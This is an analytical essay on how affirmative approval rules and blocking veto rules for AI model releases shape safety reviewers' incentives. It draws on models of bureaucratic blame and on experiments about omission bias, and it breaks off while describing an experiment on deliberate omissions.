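# Blame and reviewer incentives under approval and veto rules for AI releases

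## Approval rules, veto rules and the errors a reviewer can make

A safety review is a check on a finished product before it reaches the public. New aircraft, medicines, pesticides and nuclear plants all go through one, and AI developers and governments have started to build similar checks for new AI models. A *reviewer*, who may be one person or a committee, inside or outside the organisation, judges from the evidence whether the product is safe enough to release. *Management* means the people who propose the release and gain from it, usually the chief executive and the product leaders.

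An organisation can give the reviewer power over a release in two ways. Under an *affirmative approval rule*, the release may not go ahead until the reviewer approves it. Under a *blocking veto rule*, the release goes ahead unless the reviewer blocks it, usually within a set time. The two rules only have to differ in their *default*, which is what happens when the reviewer does nothing.

Schools get parents' permission for trips in different ways. One school takes a child to the climbing wall only if a parent has signed a slip. Another takes every child unless a parent objects by a deadline. Parents can keep their child at home in either case. But many parents never see the letter, and their child then misses the trip at the first school and goes climbing at the second.

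OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in mid-2026 in effect followed an approval rule. The company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, it instead began with a limited preview for a small group of partners at the US government's request, and launched broadly only after the government gave a "green light" in July. The arrangement was voluntary on paper, and *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, calls the executive order that set up review before release "voluntary." It still worked as an approval rule because OpenAI waited for a yes. Under a veto rule, the company would have shown officials the model, told them the launch date, and launched on that date unless they objected.

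So the name of a scheme is a poor guide to its default. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to certify the most capable AI models roughly as the US government certifies aircraft, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval. The word "explicit" matters because if a product can go on sale once a deadline for denying it passes, the regulator holds a veto, even if the statute calls it approval. The same proposal notes that the US drug law of 1938 required firms to gain approval but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug.

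Congress now has proposals for both an approval rule and a veto rule. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison of bills in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the draft SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, spoke of "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", which describes a veto.

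### Wrongful release and wrongful hold

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. In a *wrongful release*, the reviewer lets through something they should have held back. In a *wrongful hold*, the reviewer blocks or delays something that should have gone out.

Most of the literature calls these errors Type I and Type II, but which error gets which label depends on the writer's starting hypothesis. In statistics, a Type I error means rejecting a starting hypothesis that is true, and a Type II error means failing to reject one that is false. A Type I error is therefore a false alarm that leads to a wrongful hold if the hypothesis is "this product is harmless", but a wrongful release if it is "this product is unsafe until someone shows otherwise". Critics of drug regulation such as Cohrssen and Miller (2016), in *The FDA's Dr. Nos*, use Type I for the wrongful release. Economists who study committees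 often use it for the rejection of a good project, and environmental writers use both conventions. Usage can be inconsistent even within a single article. The line under Cohrssen and Miller's title refers to the FDA's "fear of Type II errors", while the text below it argues that officials prefer Type II errors and dread Type I.

A second complication, which matters more for blame, is that a decision can be right on the evidence and still turn out badly. If a reviewer correctly lets through a hundred products that each carry a 1% chance of serious harm, about one will do serious harm, and the people it hurts are unlikely to care that the odds were good. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, remarked in an article for the Hoover Institution that a perceived wrongful release is much the same as a real one, which seems right as far as the regulator's career is concerned.

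Holds rarely get this treatment, because people can't see what an unreleased product would have done. Nobody can point to the harm that a correct hold prevented, and few people notice the benefit lost to a wrongful one. Cohrssen and Miller call the wrongful hold of a drug "a media non-event". The low visibility of holds pushes reviewers towards caution under both rules, since the effects of a hold are equally hidden whether the reviewer vetoed the product or never approved it. Arguments about cautious regulators often conflate the effect of visibility with the effect of the default, though the two are separate.

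AI releases may also not share the drug pattern. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced GPT-5.6's limited preview the day it began, in a post that opened "Bad news: at the request of the US government". People who followed the company knew about the delay and whom to hold responsible, but they could not know whether it was a mistake.

### Which errors are the reviewer's own act

An *error of commission* is harm that follows from acting, and an *error of omission* is harm that follows from not acting. The same mistake can be either, depending on whether the reviewer works under an approval rule or a veto rule.

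| | Wrongful release | Wrongful hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Affirmative approval rule** | Commission: the reviewer said yes, and the approval carries the reviewer's signature | Can be pure omission: the reviewer never answered |
| **Blocking veto rule** | Omission: the reviewer raised no objection in time | Commission: the reviewer said no, on the record |

Miller, a committed critic of the FDA, recalls in his article that a supervisor there agreed that the data on a new form of insulin were compelling but refused to sign the approval, for fear of how so quick a decision would look if anything went wrong. This one recollection shows only that the motive exists.

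The distinctions in the table are slightly less sharp than they look. Under an approval rule, a reviewer can refuse outright, which is an act, but seldom needs to. Asking for one more test or moving the file to next month's meeting has the same effect for as long as the delay lasts. Under a veto rule, many organisations would want the reviewer to record "no objection" in writing rather than let the deadline pass, and that record is much like a signature. How much like one depends on how people assign blame, which definitions cannot settle.

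### What management gains and loses

Management's stakes differ from the reviewer's. Management proposed the product and profited from it, but if the release goes wrong under an approval rule, it can defend itself with a signed document in which the reviewer judged the product safe enough. A chief executive can tell a board, a court or a newspaper that the company asked the right people and that they agreed.

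Under a veto rule the cover is thinner. If the reviewer recorded "no objection", management can still argue that the safety team had its thirty days and found nothing to complain about. If the reviewer left no record at all, perhaps because nobody opened the file, management owns the decision alone. A chief executive who worries about lawsuits might therefore like an approval rule more than one would expect, so long as the approvals keep coming. (Reviewers look for cover too: Cohrssen and Miller accuse the FDA of using panels of outside experts to provide it.)

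Under either rule, management loses sales, and perhaps its lead over a competitor, when a reviewer wrongly holds a release. A veto comes with a name, a date and presumably some reasons, so management can contest the reasons or at least tell investors who stopped the launch. Under an approval rule, management may have nothing to contest, because the file is still "under review".

A reviewer's delay also affects management differently under the two rules. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, compared American agencies that screen new products in advance with agencies that set standards for hazards already in use. Huber argued that under screening, each month of delay postpones the applicant's income and uses up patent life, whereas under standard setting, delay saves the firm money because it need not comply until the agency acts. Something similar should hold for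 AI releases. Management has good reason to press a reviewer for a decision when it needs approval to release, but not when the release will go ahead unless the reviewer vetoes it.

### The simple prediction, and why it might be false

People tend to judge harm by omission as less bad than equal harm by commission, and to prefer causing harm by omission. Psychologists call this tendency *omission bias* and have measured it in many experiments. From this bias and the table, we can predict that reviewers who mind being blamed will avoid whichever error would be their own act. Under an approval rule that error is a wrongful release, so they will approve too rarely. Under a veto rule it is a wrongful hold, so they will veto too rarely.

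A reviewer's *release threshold* is the highest probability of harm at which they still let a release go ahead. *Excessive caution* means having a release threshold below the one that minimises expected harm to everyone affected, including harm from delay. *Deference* means following management's wishes when the reviewer's own evidence points the other way, or when the reviewer never gathered any.

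This is a hypothesis to test, and there are reasons to doubt both halves of it. A veto-holder's whole job is to object, so people may not treat a veto-holder's silence as a mere omission, just as they wouldn't excuse a lifeguard who watched a swimmer drown because he did nothing. The prediction about approval rules assumes that staying silent is comfortable. It may be comfortable for a government agency, since Cohrssen and Miller say that drug companies hesitate to antagonise the FDA and mostly comply with its demands. But a reviewer who is employed by the company and pressed daily by its chief executive to sign may find it easier to do so. In that case an approval rule would also encourage deference.

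The prediction is also not true by definition, because a reviewer who is fully informed, has unlimited time and cares only about outcomes would release the same models under both rules. Suppose that a new model has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of harm, that holding it removes the danger, and that holding a harmless model costs its users and its maker $5 million. (The figures are invented.) Releasing the model costs $2 million on average, and holding it costs $4.9 million, which is 98% of $5 million. The reviewer therefore releases it, by saying yes under an approval rule or by not objecting under a veto rule. If the chance of harm is 10% instead, releasing costs $10 million on average and holding costs $4.5 million, so the reviewer stops the model, by withholding the yes or by saying no. Neither calculation depends on what happens by default if the reviewer does nothing.

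If real reviewers behave differently under the two rules, then, the difference must come from something that this ideal reviewer lacks. The prediction is based on one possible cause, blame. The others are effort, time and information, which can produce much the same pattern even when reviewers don't fear blame.

The effect of limited time is the easiest to see. If a reviewer has fifty files and enough hours for thirty, the other twenty products stay unreleased under an approval rule and are all released under a veto rule. An outsider who counted decisions would think the reviewer too cautious in the first case and too lenient in the second, though in both the reviewer was just busy. Huber noted that when American regulation stalls, whole agencies likewise keep new risks out and leave old ones in place.

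A reviewer's wish to avoid work has less symmetrical effects under the two rules. Under a veto rule, a reviewer who does nothing defers to management, and the release goes ahead. Under an approval rule, doing nothing holds up the release, so management will press for a decision, and the easiest way to end the pressure may be to sign the file unread. Laziness could then lead to either a wrongful hold or a careless approval, depending on how hard management pushes.

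The choice of rule affects what information a reviewer receives. Under an approval rule, an applicant must supply evidence good enough to win approval, whereas a firm that can proceed unless the reviewer objects has less reason to volunteer anything alarming. Huber illustrates why this matters with a pesticide that needs $20 million of tests before the regulator will license it. If the maker expects to earn only $19 million, it never applies, even if the pesticide is perfectly safe. The public then loses a useful product without any reviewer having made a decision about it.

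Existing schemes also tend to tie the default to a burden of proof. In Huber's account, advance screening admits only what is "acceptably safe", while standard setting excludes only what is "unacceptably hazardous", and many products lie between. The FDA could reject a food additive by saying it did not know the additive's effects. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, could not restrict a hazard on that basis. When it tried to limit workers' exposure to benzene, the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the agency had to demonstrate a significant risk. Standard setting resembles a blocking veto, although it deals mostly with hazards already in use, and the burden of proof matters for both. A veto-holder who must prove danger will stop fewer releases than an approver who may demand proof of safety, even if neither considers blame. Isolating the effect of blame therefore requires changing the default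 while keeping the burden of proof, the workload and the evidence the same.

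## Models of a reviewer who wants to avoid blame

The derivation below uses simple algebra to put numbers on the prediction about blame and defaults. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a published result. It leaves out effort, time and information, so the reviewer considers only blame.

### A release threshold made only of blame

Suppose a reviewer has studied a product and puts the probability that it will do serious harm at p. If they release it and harm follows, they take blame R. If they hold it and it would have been harmless, they take blame H. Correct decisions bring no blame and no credit. On average, then, a release costs the reviewer pR and a hold costs (1 − p)H. The reviewer releases when pR is the smaller amount, which rearranges to:

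p/(1 − p) < H/R

The left-hand side is the odds of harm. If a wrongful release brings nine times as much blame as a wrongful hold, the reviewer releases anything with odds of harm below 1 to 9, meaning a probability of harm below 10%.

The default matters only once people blame errors of omission less than errors of action. Let d be the *omission discount*, the fraction of full blame that an error attracts when it results from omission. Under an approval rule, the reviewer can hold a product by staying silent, so the blame for a wrongful hold falls to dH and the limit on the odds becomes dH/R. Under a veto rule, the reviewer can release a product by staying silent, so the blame for a wrongful release falls to dR and the limit becomes H/(dR). The veto limit is therefore 1/d² times the approval limit, whatever the values of H and R. The discount is squared because changing the rule moves it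 from one error to the other.

If people blame omissions half as much as acts (d = 0.5), the odds that a reviewer will tolerate are four times higher under a veto rule. In probabilities, the release thresholds come out like this:

| Blame for each error | Approval rule | No omission discount | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 9, H = 1 | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| R = 1, H = 3 | 60% | 75% | 86% |

The top row might describe an official who dreads a scandal. Such an official stops anything with more than an 18% chance of harm, even under a veto rule. The bottom row might describe an employee whose chief executive would be angrier about a lost launch than about an accident that may never happen. Such an employee releases products that will more likely than not do serious harm, even under an approval rule. Changing the rule moves both thresholds, but whether the reviewer is broadly cautious or deferential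 depends on the ratio H/R.

Whether a low threshold is excessively cautious depends on the real stakes. In the earlier example, the model might cause $100 million of harm and holding it wrongly would cost $5 million, so the best threshold is at odds of 1 to 20, or just under 5%. The official in the top row gets this about right under an approval rule but is far too lenient under a veto rule. If the possible harm were only $20 million, the best threshold would be 20%, and the same official would be much too cautious under an approval rule and nearly right under a veto rule.

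People need not discount both kinds of omission equally. If they treat a veto-holder's silence like that of the lifeguard who watched a swimmer drown, they might apply a discount factor of 0.5 to silent holds but 0.9 to silent releases. The change of rule would then multiply the odds by 1/(0.5 × 0.9), or about 2.2, instead of 4. All of these discounts are illustrative, and only experiments can measure the real ones.

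### Hidden holds and signed votes

A reviewer is blamed for a wrongful hold only if somebody finds out about it. If only one wrongful hold in ten is discovered, H falls to a tenth of its former size, and the thresholds in the top row drop to about 0.6% under an approval rule and 2% under a veto rule. The default still changes the odds by a factor of four, which is less than the tenfold effect of secrecy.

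Secrecy doesn't protect a reviewer from management, who know about every hold and may think all of them wrong. Suppose that management imposes a penalty of H for every hold, including the justified ones. The reviewer then releases whenever pR is less than H. With R = 1 and H = 3, this is always true because p can't exceed 1, so the reviewer never holds a release. Under an approval rule, an omission discount of 0.5 is not enough to change that.

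An organisation could also require the reviewer to vote yes or no by a set date and sign a statement of reasons, so that staying silent is no longer an option. The reviewer would then have signed the decision whichever error occurred, which should push d towards 1. At d = 0.9, the thresholds in the top row become 9% under an approval rule and 11% under a veto rule, so the choice of rule hardly matters any more. But in the bottom row, the thresholds converge on 75%. Signed votes don't make either rule safe, because they don't change who is angry with the reviewer or why.

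### When only one side complains

The derivation takes H and R as given. Several economists have modelled where such penalties come from, usually tracing them to complaints.

In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) considered officials who decide whether clients get something they want, such as a visa, a medical procedure or release by the police. The official gathers evidence about whether the client should have it. Superiors can't check every case, so they mostly investigate when a client complains, and they penalise the official if they find a mistake. Clients complain when they are wrongly refused, but not when they are wrongly favoured. Prendergast argues that officials will therefore be tempted to grant requests they should refuse.

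In an invented example of how strong the temptation can be, an official is 80% sure that a client should be refused. Superiors investigate 90% of complaints and 10% of cases without a complaint. A refusal has a 20% chance of being a mistake, and the resulting complaint has a 90% chance of being investigated, so refusing carries an 18% risk of a penalty. An approval has an 80% chance of being a mistake but only a 10% chance of being investigated, so approving carries an 8% risk, and the official approves. This is the release threshold again, with the investigation rates of 90% and 10% in place of H and R.

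In Prendergast's model, superiors anticipate this, and their best response looks like bad management. They ignore some justified complaints, spend more effort on cases that nobody has complained about, and let officials take longer over decisions than the evidence requires. Each of these would help in the numerical example. If superiors investigated only 40% of complaints, an honest refusal would be as safe as giving in. It would also be as safe if the investigation rates stayed the same but the official waited until they were 90% sure.

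In a release review, management corresponds to the client in Prendergast's model. It will protest about a hold it thinks is mistaken, but it is unlikely to report that the reviewer approved something too easily. The analogy is imperfect because Prendergast's clients lose nothing when an official wrongly says yes, whereas a wrongful release can injure people who complain loudly. The incentive to approve is therefore likely to be strongest when the harms are slow, widely spread or hard to trace to the product. An organisation that worries about those harms could audit some releases that have drawn no complaints.

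In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), a working version of a 2007 article, Prendergast later asked what sort of person should do such a job. Officials in the model must put in effort to reach accurate decisions, and they differ in how much they care about their clients. Sympathy makes an official work harder only if the client wants an accurate decision. A heart patient wants bypass surgery only if it is needed, so a sympathetic doctor has reason to diagnose carefully. A tax evader would prefer an inaccurate decision, so the tax office gets better work from inspectors who dislike evaders. Clients also lose less from careless work if they can get unfavourable mistakes corrected, which strengthens the case for an unsympathetic official.

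Management probably falls between the patient and the tax evader, because it doesn't want a disaster but would like to release a doubtful product. If the model applies here, an organisation would get more careful reviews from people who are somewhat hostile to launches than from people who share management's enthusiasm. But it might struggle to hire them. When applicants' leanings vary widely and the employer can't see them, the job in Prendergast's model attracts both the people the employer most wants and those it least wants, while those in the middle stay away.

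*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) added the official's reputation for competence. Its example is a state commission that regulates an electricity company's prices. The company's costs may be high or low, and the commissioner has only imperfect evidence about them. The commissioner can be tough (cut the price) or generous (leave it alone). Commissioners want to decide correctly, but they also want future employers and professional colleagues to think they are able. The company knows its own costs, and it makes it known that it will publicise a commissioner's mistake only if the commissioner has been tough.

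Able commissioners don't mind this threat, because they expect to be right and publicity will confirm it. Less able commissioners know that a tough decision could expose them, while a generous one leaves outsiders unsure of their ability, so they are sometimes generous even when their own evidence supports a tough decision. They can't do this every time, because a tough decision would then prove ability and they would want to make one too. Leaver shows that they mix the two, so generous decisions happen too often.

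The bias can run in either direction. If outsiders learned only about mistakes made by generous commissioners, the less able ones would be tough instead, to hide their mistakes. The bias disappears when outsiders learn about all mistakes or about none. The same mechanism could therefore explain both a price regulator who is too soft and a drug regulator who is too cautious because only approved drugs can fail in public.

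It also suggests a limit to what signed votes can do. Outsiders can learn from a signature who made a decision and on what grounds, but Leaver's result depends on their learning whether the decision was right. If the reviewer held back a product, somebody would have to keep testing it and publish the result. Leaver recommends independent public audits that report good decisions as well as mistakes, and support for groups, such as consumers, who would complain from the other side.

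Leaver also tested the idea on American state commissions and electricity companies in the 1980s. Commissioners with short terms need another job sooner, so they should worry more about reputation and therefore open fewer price reviews when a company's costs fall, which is when a review would hurt the company. The rival theory, that companies buy regulators' favour, predicts fewer reviews under long terms, because there is more time to build a corrupt relationship. The data supported Leaver's theory. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the yearly chance of a review where costs were falling fastest, and with no rise where they were growing fastest.

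This is some of the most relevant evidence for any of these models, because a commission that does nothing leaves the company's price in place, so inaction favours the company as it would favour management under a veto rule. But the test can't isolate the effect of the default, because a review also reveals the company's cost data in court, so acting also exposes the commission. Leaver also concedes that commissioners with longer terms may simply have had more time to learn the job.

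### Reviewers who know less than management

A reviewer may defer to a subordinate even without fear of blame. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished the formal right to decide from real authority, meaning effective control over what happens. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into learning which of several projects are good, knowing that some would be disastrous. A superior who succeeds chooses the project. One who learns nothing does best to accept whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly is too risky and their interests partly match. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior keeps the formal right to decide.

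In the basic version of Aghion and Tirole's model, a proposal that doesn't suit the superior brings the superior no benefit but does no harm. A bad AI release, by contrast, can do serious harm, so a safety reviewer who knows nothing about a particular release has to rely on how often management's submissions cause harm. If 1 product in 100 does serious harm, a reviewer who accepts a risk of up to 5% signs everything unread, while one who accepts only 0.6% holds everything unread. If evidence is hard to gather, a reviewer could do either without being lazy or cowardly. Aghion and Tirole compare a superior who keeps the formal right to decide with one who gives it away. They do not compare approval and veto rules, which set different defaults.

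The average record also depends on how the reviewer behaves. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, modelled a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm can run up to two tests, whose results everyone sees, and may then submit the product, test further or abandon it. The regulator wants a higher standard of quality than the firm does. (Carpenter and Ting write that the regulator "may veto" a submission, but nothing goes on sale without a yes, so theirs is an approval rule.)

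A good product and a slightly weaker one can show the same test results. If the regulator accepted every product with those results, it would let in too many weak ones, but rejecting them all would lose good ones. In many cases the regulator's best policy is to accept some proportion, chosen so that makers of weaker products gain nothing on average by submitting them too early. As a result, even a perfectly rational regulator accepts some weak products and rejects some good ones, and the average quality of the products submitted is often exactly the regulator's minimum.

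The cost of testing determines which bad products are likely to be approved. After a short period of tests, wrongful releases should come more often from firms that can test cheaply, which are usually the large ones. After a long period, they should come more often from firms that find testing expensive, because the regulator takes a firm's willingness to keep paying as a sign of quality. Carpenter and Ting looked for this pattern in FDA approvals, using later additions to safety labels for 196 drugs and withdrawals from foreign markets in a sample of 1,071. Among drugs that larger firms had developed slowly, errors became rarer as the firm's experience grew, as the model predicts. The evidence for the prediction about quickly developed drugs was mixed. These measures are rough, since a label can change because of something nobody could have known when the FDA approved the drug.

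Carpenter and Ting add that p, the probability of harm in the threshold formula, depends partly on the threshold, because a developer that expects a lenient reviewer has less reason to pay for another round of tests before asking for a release. Blame appears in their model only in a footnote, as an assumption that the regulator's reputation suffers more when it approves a product that it would have rejected had it known what the firm knew. They do not compare defaults.

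### Reviewers who know better and still agree

Good evidence against a proposal may not be enough to make a reviewer object. *Partisanship and the Effectiveness of Oversight* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2008) models an executive who proposes a new policy and an overseer who accepts or rejects it. Both want the policy to turn out well, but they care much more about looking competent, and the public judges their competence before anyone knows how the policy has worked.

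In the model, a competent person's evidence about the policy is always right, and an incompetent person's is right half the time. If an executive has an 80% chance of being competent and proposes whatever their own evidence favours, the proposal is right 90% of the time. A competent overseer will then disagree with it only 10% of the time and an incompetent one 50% of the time, so disagreement is a sign of incompetence. If the public initially gives the overseer a 50% chance of being competent, an overseer who reveals only that they disagree sees that estimate fall to about 17%.

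Overseers have some private sense of how good they are, and if only the confident ones object, an objection also signals confidence. With the numbers above, this offsets the damage from objecting only if an overseer's sense of their own ability is correct more than about 83% of the time. Below that level, nobody objects to anything, and Fox and Van Weelden show that there are always cases in which objections would have helped the public. Above it, confident overseers object whenever their evidence contradicts the proposal, and less confident ones sometimes copy them to look confident. Overseers may then object too often.

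As a remedy, Fox and Van Weelden propose an overseer who benefits, up to a point, when the executive looks bad, such as the opposition party. For product releases, the equivalent might be a reviewer from a rival team or an outside body that builds its reputation by finding faults. A reviewer who is independent but has no stake in how management looks may end up approving everything. Prendergast also argues for unsympathetic officials, though for quite different reasons.

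Fox and Van Weelden assume that the public judges the overseer before the results are known, and much depends on this assumption. It seems reasonable for harms that take years to appear, but it fits badly when a product fails in its first week and people want to know who approved it. Fox and Van Weelden maintain that some early feedback would not fundamentally change their main conclusions, but a quick and obvious disaster would give the public more feedback than that.

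Their model also doesn't include a default outcome for when the overseer does nothing. They apply the same equations to Congress approving a President's initiative and to Congress letting a President's interpretation of a law stand. If Congress does nothing, the initiative dies but the interpretation survives. This difference has no effect in the model because the overseer always gives an explicit answer. In the terms used above, d equals 1.

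Buisseret, an economist then at Warwick University, described the opposite danger: if voters elect the overseer separately from the proposer, the overseer may reject good proposals to build a reputation. Electing the two together weakens that temptation. Similarly, a company's safety reviewer who shares in a launch's success would have less to gain from rejecting it to build a reputation, but would also have a reason to want the launch.

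### Checks that management must pass and checks it may ask for

The closest work to the choice between approval and veto rules concerns presidents and wars. In *Complementary Constraints*, Nzelibe and Stephenson (2010) asked how sensible voters would divide blame when a President acts alone, when the President needs the consent of Congress, and when asking for that consent is optional.

The model starts with a President who acts alone. To the voter, a successful war is worth 1, no war 0.5 and a failed war 0, so the voter wants a war only if its chance of success is above 50%. Only the President knows that chance. There is a 25% probability that a pro-war interest group has captured the President, in which case any war is worth an extra 0.4 to the President. The voter can influence the President only through the next election, and winning it is worth 1 to the President. The voter's best strategy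 is to re-elect the President after a successful war, vote the President out after a failed one, and re-elect with a probability of 60% if there was no war.

Compared with doing nothing, the President loses 0.6 from a failed war and gains only 0.4 from a successful one. The voter deliberately blames failure more than they credit success, to offset a bias they can't see in the President. This works imperfectly. An honest President now needs a 55% chance of success and so passes up a few wars that the voter would have wanted. A captured President still goes to war whenever the chance of success is above 35%.

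If Congress must also agree to a war, it will stop some of the bad ones, so voters no longer need to punish failure as harshly. Nzelibe and Stephenson use this to explain why leaders who involve others in a decision seem to shed responsibility for it. They argue that voters are behaving sensibly, because an action that has passed a second check is less likely to be a biased one, though commentators often attribute the effect to voters' confusion. Since the President has less to fear from failure, adding a check does not necessarily reduce the amount of action. Stephenson and Nzelibe (2010) reach that conclusion in a formal version of the argument, *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes*.

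Nzelibe and Stephenson find that voters do best when the President can choose whether to ask Congress for approval. Voters can then treat a President who acted alone differently from one who asked first, and they can also reward or punish Congress. A President with doubts about a war may ask Congress as a kind of insurance.

The same could be true of a chief executive and a safety reviewer. Where approval is mandatory, outsiders can see from the reviewer's signature that the release passed a check, so they have grounds to blame management less if it goes wrong. Where asking is optional, a chief executive who launches without asking takes on all the risk of blame, and asking gives some protection. OpenAI's wait for government approval of GPT-5.6, which was formally voluntary, looks something like the optional case. Approval protects management only if the reviewer sometimes refuses, because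 outsiders have no reason to blame management less if every release passes. The protection also depends on outsiders being able to tell who decided what, and Nzelibe and Stephenson accept that this gets harder as more people take part.

In each modeled arrangement that includes Congress, the President gets protection from blame only if Congress explicitly approves. None lets the President announce a plan and go ahead unless Congress objects in time. How much blame would then move from the President to a silent Congress depends on whether voters take silence as consent, a fact about voters that can't be derived from any of these models.

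## Experiments on harmful acts, harmful omissions and accountability

How much a change of default affects a reviewer depends on how much less people blame omissions than acts, and the formal models can't give the size of that difference. Psychologists have tried to measure it, mostly with short fictional stories called vignettes. A typical experiment describes the same harm twice, once caused by something a person did and once by something the person failed to do, and asks people to judge both.

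### The size of omission bias

In the best-known vignette, a club player named John faces Ivan Lendl, a top professional, in the final of a tennis tournament. At dinner the night before, John recalls that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. John recommends the dressing in one ending, while in another Lendl chooses it unprompted and John keeps quiet. Lendl gets a stomach ache either way, and John wins the match.

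In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave this story to 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania, who rated John's morality in each ending on a scale from 0 to −100. Thirty-seven (65%) rated the silence as less bad than the recommendation, one rated it as worse, and the rest rated the two equally. A second story, about a witness to a car accident who either lies to the police or says nothing, gave almost the same result (68%). Among the students who drew a distinction, the gap averaged 28 points and ranged from 1 to 70.

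Most of the students who judged John's silence less harshly explained that he had done less to cause the illness. Further experiments in the same paper suggested that people see it this way partly because the harm would have happened even if John had been absent or had not known about the allergy. The default likewise determines what would happen without a reviewer. The product would still come out under a veto rule, but not under an approval rule.

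Unlike a safety reviewer, though, John wants to hurt Lendl. In another experiment, Spranca and colleagues removed the malice by asking 48 people to make a treatment decision themselves. A patient had an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A procedure would remove that danger but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. A control version swapped the two percentages. Across both versions, people rated doing nothing about 16 points higher than treating, on a scale from −100 to 100. One person who preferred inaction despite its higher risk wrote that with the procedure "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

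Participants favoured the more dangerous inaction in only 13% of comparisons, and the more dangerous treatment in 2%. So omission bias is common when people judge someone else's conduct, but it seldom leads them to choose the more dangerous option when the risks are clearly stated, as they rarely are for reviewers.

The same researchers asked whether people give extra credit for good acts as well as extra blame for bad ones. In this story, a railway mechanic can switch a runaway train between two tracks, with men working on both. Of 32 people who gave usable answers, 21 thought it worse to divert the train towards three men than to let it roll towards three. People gave no similar extra credit for diverting it from three men towards two. Ten ranked that above letting the train roll towards two, and nine ranked it below. A reviewer who expects to be treated this way has more to lose by acting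 wrongly than to gain by acting well.

### Vaccines, replications and the average effect

Parents face a similar choice about vaccines. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes an experiment the pair published in 1990, in which people imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. When asked for the highest vaccine death rate they would tolerate, most people answered well below 9 in 10,000. Their average answer was about 5 in 10,000, and some would tolerate no risk from the vaccine.

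A parent who stops at 5 gives one death from the vaccine as much weight as two from the flu, an omission discount of 0.5. The average for all parents would be milder, because this figure leaves out those who showed no reluctance. The bias shrank sharply when the experimenters said that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway, so part of the reluctance was about creating new victims. A later study provides some evidence from outside the laboratory, finding that mothers with a stronger bias were more resistant to the real vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

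Critics, chiefly Connolly and Reb, replied that vaccination is too complicated a subject to show a general bias, and that asking people to balance small probabilities may produce answers they wouldn't give to a plain question. Others doubted that the effect would persist if people saw only one version of a story.

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, tested that last doubt. They repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans recruited online, gave each person one ending per story, and registered their predictions and methods before collecting data. People still judged the act more harshly than the omission, with a gap in immorality ratings of 0.45 standard deviations for the tennis story and 0.47 for the witness story. With a gap of 0.45, a randomly chosen person who read about the act would give a harsher rating than one who read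 about the omission about 62% of the time.

Participants in this replication also judged the omissions less intentional, although the stories gave John and the witness the same motive throughout. Like these participants, someone who reads about a disaster in the news sees only one ending. They may assume that a silent reviewer overlooked the danger, even if the reviewer saw it and let the deadline pass.

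*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) pooled 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. That range runs from a bias that would be hard to notice to one that would be obvious. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions, as in the treatment experiment. There were some signs that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones, though the effect survived most corrections for this. Yeung's earlier analysis, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, also covered 21 samples but put the average at 0.80, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model.

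These averages compare the gap between acts and omissions with the spread of people's ratings, not with the full blame for an act, so none of them is an omission discount. If nearly everyone rated the act 80 and the omission 75, the gap could be several standard deviations wide while the discount stayed close to 1.

### Inaction and the status quo

In the vaccine problem, doing nothing also keeps things as they are. The same is true under an approval rule, where a product stays off the market until the reviewer approves it. Under a veto rule, the product is released unless the reviewer acts to stop it, so doing nothing no longer keeps things as they are.

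In a 1992 experiment that Baron and Ritov summarise in their later paper, Ritov and Baron separated reluctance to act from attachment to the status quo. When keeping the status quo required an act and giving it up did not, people tended to give it up. When both options required an act, they showed no preference for the status quo. This suggests that apparent attachment to the status quo is largely reluctance to act, which supports the idea that a veto rule would make reviewers more lenient.

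Maurice Schweitzer found some attachment to the status quo even when neither option was an omission, as did Baron and Ritov in their 1994 experiments. If the biases toward inaction and the status quo are both real, both favor a hold under an approval rule, since a hold is inaction and also leaves the world unchanged. Under a veto rule, the bias toward inaction favors letting the release proceed, while the bias toward the status quo favors blocking it. Moving from approval to veto should then make reviewers less cautious, but not necessarily as lenient as they were strict under the approval rule.

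### Letting the clock run out

People may also choose omissions deliberately, because they expect to escape blame or punishment for them. *The omission strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) tested this with a game. One player, the taker, could take either 10 or 90 cents of a dollar and leave the rest to another player, the owner. If the taker instead let a 15-second timer run out, the taker got 85 cents and the owner got nothing. Letting the timer run out was therefore worse for both players than openly taking 90 cents.

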